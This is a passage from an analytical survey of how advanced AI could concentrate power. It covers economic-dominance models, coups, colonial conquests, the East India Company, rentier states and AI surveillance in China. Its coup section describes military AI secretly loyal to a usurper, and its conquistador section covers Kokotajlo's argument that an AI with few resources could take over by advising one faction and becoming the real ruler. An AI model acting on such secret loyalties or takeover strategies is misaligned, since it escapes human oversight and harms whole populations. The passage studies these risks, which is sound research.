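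Members of such an alliance might worry that it would later split again. If 51 of 100 equal traders can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split. Davidson answers that some would take the risk, that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the group together, and that AI might let members make binding promises not to split again. A single country would face less of this risk, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

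These objections greatly narrow the claim that the largest economy will outgrow the world. A country or bloc might still do so if it had over half of world output, accepted slower growth for a while, and kept its technology from spreading. It would need customs officers who could not be bribed and companies that obeyed export bans at great cost to themselves. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized the American government might manage this by using obedient AI to run it. Such a group would have solved much of its coordination problem before it began to dominate economically, by capturing a state and replacing its staff.

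### First movers in space

A country might also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy. Davidson points out that a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new energy, especially if others saw the danger of letting it take more. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90 percent of output when it divided up the solar system with its rivals could keep 90 percent of the resources after they had caught up with its technology.

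The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first country or company to begin mining asteroids for solar collectors would get far more than its share. Machines would do the mining, and the collectors would power more of it. The essay estimates that an actor's collecting area would be about 80 times as large after four years. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The owner of collectors nearer the Sun could also block sunlight from a rival's. According to the essay, taking control of the Sun's energy in this way is currently legal.

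These figures come from an unpublished model, and the essay's author describes the timetable as a personal opinion. A commenter objected that nobody would get a four-year head start, because everyone with self-replicating machines would race to use them. Another doubted that a company could secretly build an industry on this scale when most of the technology doesn't exist. Davidson suggested in the same discussion that Earth may have so much room for growth that one actor would dominate before space mattered.

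Control of access to space could matter sooner. According to the summary of a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The guests, Davidson and Avi Parrack, discuss whether the United States could then keep its rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. A launch monopoly would help a country claim resources only while it could protect its rockets on the ground.

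### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before its competitors do and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's capacity for mental work, but it would also need machines, vehicles and factories. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could afford.

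The company would therefore have to own machines that built more machines. If it acquired $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else. But Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion would take nearly nine years. By then, competitors would probably have comparable AI. Davidson later judged the scenario more plausible, because the company's software might improve greatly before it lost its lead, and better AI could design machines that doubled faster.

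A company has an advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors. But it operates under somebody else's laws, so Davidson's company has to lobby the government, fight competition cases in court, and persuade officials not to intervene while it acquires an industrial base that could also make weapons.

### A model of two competing blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the research organisation RAND, models the disagreement about diffusion with two economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening the leader's lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Whether this happens depends on the gaps between the two economies in how good their AI is (x), how widely they use it (z), and how much hardware they have to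 run it (h). The model measures these gaps in natural logarithms, so a gap of about 4.6 means the leader has a hundred times the follower's level.

Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy.

The λ terms show how each gap changes by itself. If λ₁ is −0.14, for example, copying closes half of the technology gap in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, and the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches its owner how to improve it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). A shortage of hardware holds back use (τ), but a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ). The income gap is

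y = ακ + (1 − α)(x + z),

where κ is the gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether ordinary capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and

λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

In one of Sytsma's examples, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.0625 and the right side is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.81. The leader pulls away because it learns so much from using AI, even though copying steadily erodes its technology. Slow capital delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

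Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect its lead. The leader uses its higher income to build more data centres, learns from running more AI in them, and becomes richer still, while the follower cannot afford to keep up. The spread of knowledge may therefore not be enough to equalise two economies if only one can pay for the equipment.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a model many times with randomly drawn values. The 4,000 runs each covered 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma based some ranges on evidence, such as how fast smartphones spread, but β and ρ have no historical precedent, so Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1.

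| Head start | Gaps close, fast / slow capital | Hundredfold income gap, fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

The leader gained a decisive economic advantage in about 79 percent of all runs and a hundredfold lead in income within 20 years in about 51 percent. In the 28 percent with a decisive advantage but no hundredfold lead, the gaps were widening, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years, which few people would call dominance. A longer head start hardly changed whether the gaps closed, but it made extreme dominance more common.

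The result depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, −0.30 to 0.50. Every value in the range was equally likely, so about five runs in eight assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. These runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. The loop between income and hardware drove 80 of the others, and learning from use drove two.

The ranges imply that about 1,500 runs had no intelligence explosion, and that only about one in eighteen of these produced a hundredfold gap. More than three quarters of the runs with an intelligence explosion did. The simulation is good evidence that extreme dominance usually follows if AI strongly accelerates its own improvement, and is possible but uncommon otherwise. It cannot show how likely an intelligence explosion is.

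### Acting late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and data-centre construction. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years, as a percentage of the runs that were heading for one.

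| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial, without one | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without one | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked in about a quarter of the intelligence explosions if the follower began early, compared with 11.5 percent if it began at the fivefold gap. Without an explosion, delay made weak and medium denial less effective but hardly affected strong denial. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than intensity. This conclusion fits the cases with an explosion better than those without one, where going from weak to strong denial at the same late moment tripled the success rate.

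The model changes the leader's parameters but does not include how the follower would cause that change or what it would cost. A country with a fifth of its rival's income could hardly cut off the rival's chip supply unless it controlled something the rival could not replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

Sytsma acknowledges the model's other simplifications. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that each economy makes a single good, that people save a fixed share of their income, and that AI systems do what their operators want. It also keeps its parameters fixed, although followers might copy more as the gap widened, which could turn endless divergence into a very large but stable gap. The model measures income per person, so a small country with a hundred times the income per person of a large one would not produce 99 percent of their combined output.

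The most important assumption for the question of coordination is that each bloc uses its resources efficiently. In the model, no company evades an export ban, no official takes a bribe, and nobody has to find out where a data centre is most useful. The simulations therefore cannot show that economic dominance removes these problems, either for the bloc or for whoever rules it.

### From wealth to power

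Neither Davidson nor Sytsma explains how a dominant economy would free itself from institutions. Sytsma calls it an open question whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance.

Most wealth consists of claims that somebody else has to honour. A bank balance is worth something because the bank will pay, and a patent because courts will stop people from copying the invention. Someone who owned nine tenths of the world's shares, bonds and patents would depend on courts more than a subsistence farmer does. A parliament could tax those assets, a court could cancel them, and a bank could freeze the owner's accounts.

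In Davidson's example of robots in German factories, an American company might own every robot. The company would be enormously rich, but its robots would be in Germany and subject to German law. If it refused to pay its taxes, Germany could seize them. Economic dominance achieved through trade may therefore increase the assets that other states can seize.

Owners who control production directly are in a stronger position. A company that runs the only good AI can cut off a customer without going to court, whereas a shareholder who wants to change the company's behaviour may need a court's help. The company is still vulnerable to force, since police can enter its data centre and order staff to restore the service. An owner would stop needing the law to protect its property only if it could also keep the police out. A wealthy owner could buy the means to do so, but a government would have every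 reason to intervene before the purchase was complete.

A dominant country could turn wealth into control more easily than a company could, because it already has courts and an army. Even so, controlling other countries is difficult. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia, which could respond to an attack by using nuclear weapons. A much richer country might eventually develop defences against such weapons. Forethought reports that Davidson and Parrack discuss whether dominance in space could provide these defences, and that Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

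An economy can also produce a smaller share of world output without becoming poorer. In the example with 60 and 40 units, the rest of the world falls to 2 percent of output while its own production almost triples. It could still pay for all the courts, schools and soldiers it had at the start. Its independence would depend on whether its defences still worked against a leader with fifty times its resources.

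A country's economic dominance over others also would not determine who held power within it. Even if the country produced 98 percent of world output, its government would still have to tax its own companies and direct its own economy, with all the difficulties of central planning.

### How concentrated wealth could break institutions

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) offers an account of the missing step, deliberately exploring a worst case that the paper calls a "tail risk". The scenario begins with governments that want AI badly, to compete with rivals and to pay for pensions and health care they can no longer afford. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect their secrets. The companies and the security services gradually merge into what Carvalho calls the "AI complex".

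This complex could become an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the rest of the economy. With government backing, AI companies could borrow cheaply and buy their suppliers and customers. They could also exploit firms that depend on them. Once an accounting firm has dismissed most of its staff and rebuilt its work around one company's AI, that company could raise its price until it took most of the firm's profit. An AI company could also punish a hostile firm or country by refusing to supply it, much as workers go on strike. As income tax revenue fell, governments would have to bargain with AI companies over taxes, and so over what the state could pay for.

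In this part of the argument, the companies need the state at nearly every step to grant them exemptions, finance them and keep competitors out. They capture some institutions and leave others with little real power, but they still depend on institutions. A government could withdraw its help as long as it could still function without help from the companies.

Much of this also depends on advanced AI remaining expensive. Carvalho thought DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had made it more likely that AGI would be cheap enough for small organisations and even individuals to run on their own computers. A threat to withhold AI would then carry little weight. Profits might still go to a few large platforms that sold AI services, as happened on the internet, and governments might restrict cheap AI for security reasons.

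Carvalho's second mechanism doesn't require a monopoly. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects the powerful to lose their reason to look after people whose work they no longer need, and thinks the result could be harsher than feudalism. The owner of enough robots might depend on nobody in the neighbourhood, whereas a feudal lord depended on a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, and owed them protection in return.

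People could also come to need AI sooner than its progress alone would suggest. If students hear that AI programs better than 85 percent of competitors in coding contests, fewer may bother to learn programming. The next generation would then be easier to replace, which would encourage employers to automate more. Carvalho does not estimate how strong this effect would be, and students could also use AI to learn faster.

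The essay's clearest case of bypass is a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays several kinds of tax, and spends the profit on food, clothes and servants. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household. Carvalho argues that the state would then have no transactions to tax, because the family would no longer buy or sell anything.

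But states collected taxes long before most people used money. A government could claim a tenth of the family's robots or harvest, as rulers once claimed a tenth of the grain. As with grain, it would have to find out how much there was and be able to take it, so the family could escape the tax only by hiding or defending what it owned.

The family would also have trouble leaving the market. A car factory cannot make its own chips, motors and steel, so the family would face Davidson's problem of self-sufficiency on a much smaller scale. Carvalho suggests that rich families might instead form a closed club and trade essential resources only with one another. The members would then need to agree on who owned which mine, what counted as payment, and what to do if a member accepted chips but didn't deliver the steel it owed in return.

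## Historical evidence from coups, conquests, chartered companies and rentier states

Many people have seized power from a small base, and their experience shows what new rulers have needed from others, though no ruler has yet had an army of robots. Coups show how a few plotters get an army to obey them. Conquests and chartered companies show how outsiders have come to govern societies they barely knew, and oil states show how governments behave when little of their revenue comes from taxpayers.

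### Whose support a ruler needs

La Boétie's chain of people who profit from a tyrant has a modern counterpart in selectorate theory. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone with some chance of becoming important to the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler cannot do without. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but the winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and Saddam's close kinsmen.

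Supporters stay loyal partly because a new ruler might not need them. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of money and needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. A rival could promise each of them 10 units. But once in power, the rival could choose any 10 people, and a supporter who changed sides would have about a 1% chance of being among them. The promise is therefore worth only 0.1 units on average, so the ruler can secure the loyalty of all ten by paying them slightly more than 1 unit in total, and keep the rest.

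If the ruler needs 500 supporters, the rival can promise each only 0.2 units, but a defector has a 50% chance of receiving that amount. Each supporter therefore still costs the ruler about 0.1 units, or 50 in total. In this simplified version, loyalty costs the ruler a fraction W/S of the budget, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. The full theory adds public goods, such as roads and schools. Rulers with large coalitions provide more of these because bribes shared among millions of people are worth little to each.

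A ruler who replaced all ten supporters with loyal machines would have to pay nobody. Even before replacing human supporters, AI might allow the ruler to pay them less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that Soviet leaders could easily find substitutes for disloyal officials, because almost any citizen had a small chance of promotion. A general who knew that an AI could do the job would be in a similar position to those officials.

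The theory is difficult to test. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the theory's two main concepts are in autocracies where formal rules for changing rulers are missing or do not matter. The measurements are also rough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' index of coalition size gives the Soviet Union of 1990 the same score as India, 0.75 out of 1. The theory also explains why a single supporter might hesitate to defect better than it explains how a whole army decides which side to take.

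### Coups as coordination games

In their heyday, coups transferred power as often as elections did, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, which counts around 530 coups and attempted coups since 1950. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of why some coups succeed, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that they are coordination games, in which officers try to join whichever side they expect the other officers to join. Others had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins.

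According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh builds on a standard game in which two players want different things but would both rather agree than clash. In the illustrative numbers below, commander A prefers the coup, commander B prefers the government, and both want to avoid a civil war.

| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | A gets 2, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
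| A backs the government | Both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |

Suppose B thinks A will back the coup with probability p. B's expected payoff is p from joining and 2(1 − p) from staying loyal, so B joins if p is above 2/3. An officer may therefore help overthrow a government he supports. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and not to waste their soldiers' lives.

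This explains why plotters hurry to the radio station to announce that they have already won, and why plotters can lose even when they have more force. In August 1991, the leaders of the Soviet coup had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and cancelled the attack on the parliament building.

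Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Generals succeeded more often than junior officers. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 attempts up to 2017. Plotters from the political elite succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, and plotters from outside it 29 percent. The generals' higher success rate fits Singh's theory, because colonels and majors usually command the fighting units directly, while generals have the contacts and authority to convince others that a coup is certain to succeed. But generals may also choose better moments to act.

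Orbach doubts Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters. In February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some of their undecided superiors considered joining them until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. Few Japanese officers would defy a man they regarded as divine. This amends Singh's theory more than it refutes it, since every general also knew from the emperor's order what the others would do. Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is a harder case for the theory. The plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

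### Soldiers who cannot change sides

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a usurper seize power without winning people over. It considers military AI that is openly or secretly loyal to the usurper, which Hadshar also describes for 80,000 Hours, and a small group that keeps the most capable AI for itself and uses it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. These scenarios require AI far more capable than that of 2025, and disloyal AI staff would matter only once governments or armies relied on them.

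A coup could succeed without a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Singh's theory suggests that partial automation could have a disproportionate effect. If half of an army were machines certain to obey the usurper, some human commanders who would have stayed loyal in an all-human army might join the coup because they expected it to win.

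Armies have replaced soldiers with machines before, and this seems to have made coups rarer. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of armoured vehicles per soldier with coup attempts between 1979 and 2019. As mechanization rose from zero to the upper quartile, the yearly chance of an attempt fell from 3.5 to 1.8 percent. The study controlled for income and military spending, among other things, though stable countries may still differ in ways it did not measure. Choulis and colleagues argue that officers are less willing to risk splitting the army when both sides would have tanks, because the fighting would be much more destructive. But tanks have human crews who can end up on opposite sides. Machines that all obeyed one side would remove the danger that Choulis and colleagues think deters plotters.

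AI could also make coups harder. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and letting no single person command enough of it to seize power. AI trained this way might be a better check than human soldiers. The officers Singh studied followed whoever they thought would win, but a machine built to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them even if every other unit had joined the coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) note that an AI army would need fewer people's cooperation to act, but that its makers could write limits on its use into code. They are unsure whether coups would become easier overall.

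During a coup, it can be unclear whose orders are lawful. In 1991 the Soviet plotters announced that the vice-president had lawfully replaced Mikhail Gorbachev, who was supposedly ill, while Boris Yeltsin declared their orders illegal. An AI army would have had to decide whose orders to follow. A ruler can also change the law before giving orders. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it, so officials who followed the law then had to obey Hitler. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards, but expects some to be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as contract terms that an AI company enforces through technical controls.

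A coup is a form of capture, whoever carries it out. Albrecht and colleagues found that an autocracy was about seven times as likely to be replaced by another authoritarian regime within roughly two years of a coup by outsiders, and over ten times as likely after a coup by insiders. These changes affect who rules and how they gain office, but the new rulers generally keep the old tax offices and courts.

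### Small armies that conquered empires

Conquerors start without such offices. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that the three men's conquests make it more plausible that an AI with few resources could take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him until a revolt drove the Spaniards out. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. The Spaniards then governed through puppet emperors while they put down rebellions. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannon.

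Kokotajlo concludes that these men needed only somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy than their opponents. The conquerors also fought among themselves throughout, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. An AI might similarly begin by advising one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler. Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. Afonso's victories, at least, did not depend on plague or civil war.

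Historians such as Matthew Restall have objected more generally to stories in which a handful of Spaniards conquer an empire. By Kokotajlo's figures, the army that attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 contained about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and Tlaxcala's leaders had good reason to think that they were using Cortés. Kokotajlo credits the Spaniards with unusual skill at winning allies, while the historians give more weight to what the allies wanted. On both accounts, Cortés needed the allies, and he also needed interpreters, above all an enslaved woman called Malintzin. A modern AI would not need an interpreter, but it would still have to find out which groups were enemies.

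The conquerors also needed the institutions of the people they had defeated. The Spanish crown granted settlers the right to tribute and labour from particular communities, and local lords kept collecting both. In the 1570s the viceroy of Peru adapted the Inca system of compulsory labour to send thousands of men a year to the silver mines at Potosí. In Goa, the Portuguese kept the village bodies that managed land and paid taxes, and in 1526 recorded their customs in a charter.

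Conquest was much slower where there was no central institution to capture. The Spaniards took over the Inca capital within about a year, but they did not defeat the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central ruler to capture, held out for the whole colonial period. The Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez led some 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Expeditions like this one suggest that the conquistadors' success depended heavily on what they found, although Kokotajlo thinks they had few failures.

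These cases support the claim that a small force can quickly take over a large society if that society already has a system for making people obey. They give much less support to the claim that conquerors can ignore such a system or immediately build their own. Afonso, who only wanted ports, came closer to doing without one, but he failed to take Aden in 1513, and spices continued to reach Egypt through the Red Sea.

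### How the East India Company came to rule Bengal

The English East India Company bypassed, captured and partly replaced a single government over about eighty years. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal Empire and lost, and it had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. It did better by asking for favours, and in 1717 the emperor exempted its trade in Bengal from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year.

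The Company's employees used this exemption for their own private trade, which the emperor had not intended. Bengal's customs officers still taxed Indian merchants but could do little about English ones. In 1763 a later ruler of Bengal, Mir Qasim, abolished the duties for everyone so that his own merchants could compete, and the Company went to war with him. Bypassing the customs system had worked for the Company as long as the system still burdened its competitors.

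By then the Company had chosen several of Bengal's rulers. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. He won largely because Mir Jafar, an enemy commander, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler and later replaced him with Mir Qasim.

In 1765, after another victory, the Company got the Mughal emperor to appoint it diwan, the official in charge of revenue, for Bengal and two neighbouring regions. It paid the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year for the office. The Company did not know how to operate the government it had captured. An experienced Mughal administrator, Muhammad Reza Khan, continued to run the tax collection with his own staff, and the local ruler remained formally responsible for criminal justice.

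The Company took direct control in 1772, after a severe famine and falling profits. The governor, Warren Hastings, dismissed Reza Khan and moved the treasury to Calcutta. But the Company's officials did not know how much the land could pay. They auctioned the right to collect taxes for five years, and many bidders promised more than they could raise. In 1793 the Company permanently fixed the amount due from each landholder. It no longer had to reassess the land, but it could never claim a share of better harvests. Some of the old forms lasted much longer. The Company's coins carried the name of a Mughal emperor until 1835, and its courts used Persian, the language of Mughal administration, until 1837.

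In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern disputes the idea that the East India Company was a trading firm that came to govern by accident. The Company had run courts and raised taxes in Madras and Bombay since the seventeenth century, so it had some experience of governing. But governing a port it had largely built up itself was very different from governing the millions of people in Bengal.

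The British state then slowly took over the Company. In 1772 the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan. Parliament granted it the next year on condition that the Company accept new rules for governing India. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised the Company's political and military decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territory and army.

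In the early nineteenth century, the Company had an army of around 200,000 and could have resisted any Indian court that tried to dissolve it. Parliament could still control it because its charter, directors and shareholders were in Britain, and it relied on the Royal Navy and British troops and loans. An AI company that grew powerful abroad might be similarly vulnerable at home. But the Crown took over only 85 years after the first of these laws, and many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company. A government facing a company that doubled in size every year would have to act far faster.

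### Oil states and the intelligence curse

The Company needed Bengal's farmers to stay alive and pay taxes, however badly it treated them. A government funded by oil may need very little from its citizens. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its income resembles rent from property more than earnings from work. Many think rentier states suffer from a resource curse, in which natural wealth leaves ordinary people worse off or less free.

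Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, which they call the intelligence curse. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments look after people partly because they need their work, and would lose that reason once AI did the work. They think governments also look after people because people can threaten those in power. Forethought makes a similar comparison with oil, but in describing one of several conditions that might make coups easier. Even the best outcome Drago and Laine describe is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well from the country's wealth but hardly anyone can rise by their own efforts.

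The evidence for a political resource curse is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and generally found that they did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Many oil states had been autocratic before anyone found oil there. A state too weak to collect taxes may also turn to oil for revenue, so weak institutions could be a cause of oil dependence as well as a result.

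Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the curse appeared only after the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect most of the profits. If this is correct, the curse depends heavily on who receives the income. By analogy, the intelligence curse would be worse where a government owned the AI systems or could tax them easily. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, accepts that unearned income is central to Middle Eastern politics, but argues that explaining the region's development also requires closer study of relations between business and the state.

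All three cross-country studies concern democracy, whereas Drago and Laine mainly predict neglect. The Gulf monarchies fit that prediction poorly. Their citizens pay little tax, and foreigners do most of the work in private firms, yet the rulers provide free health care and large numbers of government jobs. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised its people about $130 billion in new spending. In Qatar, where only about a tenth of the residents are citizens, migrant workers do most of the labour and receive few of these benefits. If governments simply rewarded the people whose work they needed, Qatar would treat its migrants better than its citizens.

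Drago and Laine's other reason, fear of revolt, fits these facts better. A government can deport a migrant who protests and hire another, but it cannot easily deport its citizens. The intelligence curse would therefore be most severe if AI removed the need for labour and, unlike oil, also removed the threat of revolt, for example by making citizens easy to monitor.

### Rulers who still needed people

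In all four kinds of case, rulers depended on people who could stop working for them. In selectorate theory, the Force Publique, the private army of King Leopold II of Belgium, counts as his entire winning coalition in the Congo, meaning the group whose support he needed to stay in power. Some of its soldiers mutinied in 1895. Spaniards who had backed a rival conquistador killed Pizarro in 1541. When Clive cut his officers' allowances in 1766, many of them resigned together, and he needed loyal Indian troops and officers from Madras to restore order. Most of the Indian regiments in the East India Company's Bengal army joined the rebellion of 1857 or had to be disarmed. In Iran, a rentier state with a large and well-equipped army, striking oil workers cut off most of the shah's exports in 1978. The following February, the generals declared themselves neutral and his government fell.

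A ruler with loyal machines in all these jobs would be much harder to remove than any ruler in history. The historical cases are a poorer guide to how well such a ruler could govern, because the staff who could disobey were usually also the ones who knew the country. Reza Khan's tax collectors could cheat the Company because they knew what each village owed and the Company did not.

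## Studies of surveillance and persuasion in human populations

A ruler with enough sensors, and AI to interpret their data, might not need local experts like Muhammad Reza Khan. Researchers have studied how people respond to surveillance, mostly in China, and have run large trials in which AI systems try to change people's political opinions. None of these systems was far more capable overall than people, so the studies are better evidence about how people behave than about the most an AI could do to them.

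### What monitoring could replace

People rely on trust when they can't check what others are doing. A shopkeeper who gives credit only to neighbours she knows could lend to strangers if she could see what they earned and spent. Governments that could not watch everyone have relied on informers. In communist Poland, according to *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025), the secret police recruited priests, who then recruited other informants in their area. An informer can lie, pursue a private grudge or warn the target. Using a microphone instead removes the informer, but the people who read the transcripts can still do the same things.

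Monitoring could also do some of the work of courts. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) describes a future system that would enforce every rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits. It would detect someone littering or shoplifting, link the offence to that person's government record, and impose a fine immediately. But courts also interpret unclear rules and settle disputed facts that a video does not show, such as whether a man filmed taking a bicycle owns it.

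Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes when looking for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising against the ruler, and a system flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. The ruler could investigate them all, but that would take an enormous staff or a second, better system. The ruler could also punish them all, but people have less reason to obey if innocent people get punished too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a Chinese policing platform that reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour thought to signal instability. The authorities sometimes act on its results even when they are uncertain.

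Monitoring would ease enforcement more directly than the other five constraints on coordinated action, since a ruler cannot punish what it does not notice. It would also supply some local knowledge, such as where a farmer keeps his grain, and help with disloyal agents, because a camera can watch the tax collector as well as the farmer. AI adds the capacity to process the video, most of which nobody would otherwise watch, and automatic fines would shorten the delay between offence and punishment. Monitoring would not make the ruler's promises more believable unless the subjects could monitor the ruler. It is less clear whether monitoring would make people more willing to accept the ruler.

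### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best-known study of AI surveillance, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), covers China, where police forces bought facial-recognition systems in large numbers in the 2010s. The study took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events and matched them by place and date to government purchases. It found that local police responded to unrest by buying more facial recognition in the following three months. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

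This makes it hard to tell whether the technology worked, because if troubled places buy the most AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a given place would have some too. They could then test whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

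It did. In their main estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in weather that favoured unrest increased unrest by about

0.92 − 0.23A

standard deviations, where A is how far the local stock of police AI was above average, also in standard deviations. A place with an average stock therefore saw an increase of 0.92, and a place one standard deviation above average saw 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest.

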